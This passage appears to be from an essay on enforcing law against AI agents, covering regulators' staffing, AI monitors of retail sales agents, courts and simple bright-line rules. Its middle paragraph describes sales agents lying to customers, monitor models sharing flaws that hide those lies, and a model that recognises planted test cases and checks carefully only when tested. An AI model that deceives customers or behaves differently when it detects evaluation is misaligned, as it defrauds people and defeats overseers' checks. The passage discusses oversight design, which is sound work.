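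A small team can still have an effect if it chooses its cases well. In an interview for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Political pressure may matter as much as staff numbers, since the Trump administration has attacked European fines on American technology companies.

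Regulators will probably need AI, because a large retailer's AI agents could produce far more text in a day than people could check. An AI could read all of it and pass suspicious deals to a person. Victims could also use AI to draft claims that no lawyer would take, such as one over a $200 loss.

It is hard for a regulator to tell whether its AI catches violations. If the same developer made the sales agent, the two may share flaws that lead the regulator's AI to overlook the agent's lies. The agency could use models from several developers and secretly plant known violations to see how many they find. But a model that recognises planted cases, as Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, might check carefully only when it detects a test. A human who checks a random sample by hand would provide some protection, as long as the fraud was simple enough for a human to understand.

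Courts face a similar problem. Kolt expects AI to help interpret and enforce the law as well as write it. A judge who relied on one AI to explain a contract that another had drafted might be unable to tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. Shifting the burden of proof could help. If a firm had to show that a customer's deal was fair, and could only do so in terms the judge couldn't follow, it would lose, including in some cases where the deal was fair.

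Simple rules depend less on clever enforcers. A land registry clerk can check whether 30 days have passed since an offer, or whether a pension is on a list of assets that nobody can sell, without judging whether anyone manipulated the owner. Such rules are crude, and many people would find them annoying. A legislature can also weaken or repeal them. The Dawes Act's 25-year ban on selling allotted land was easy to apply, but after 19 years Congress let officials lift it early.
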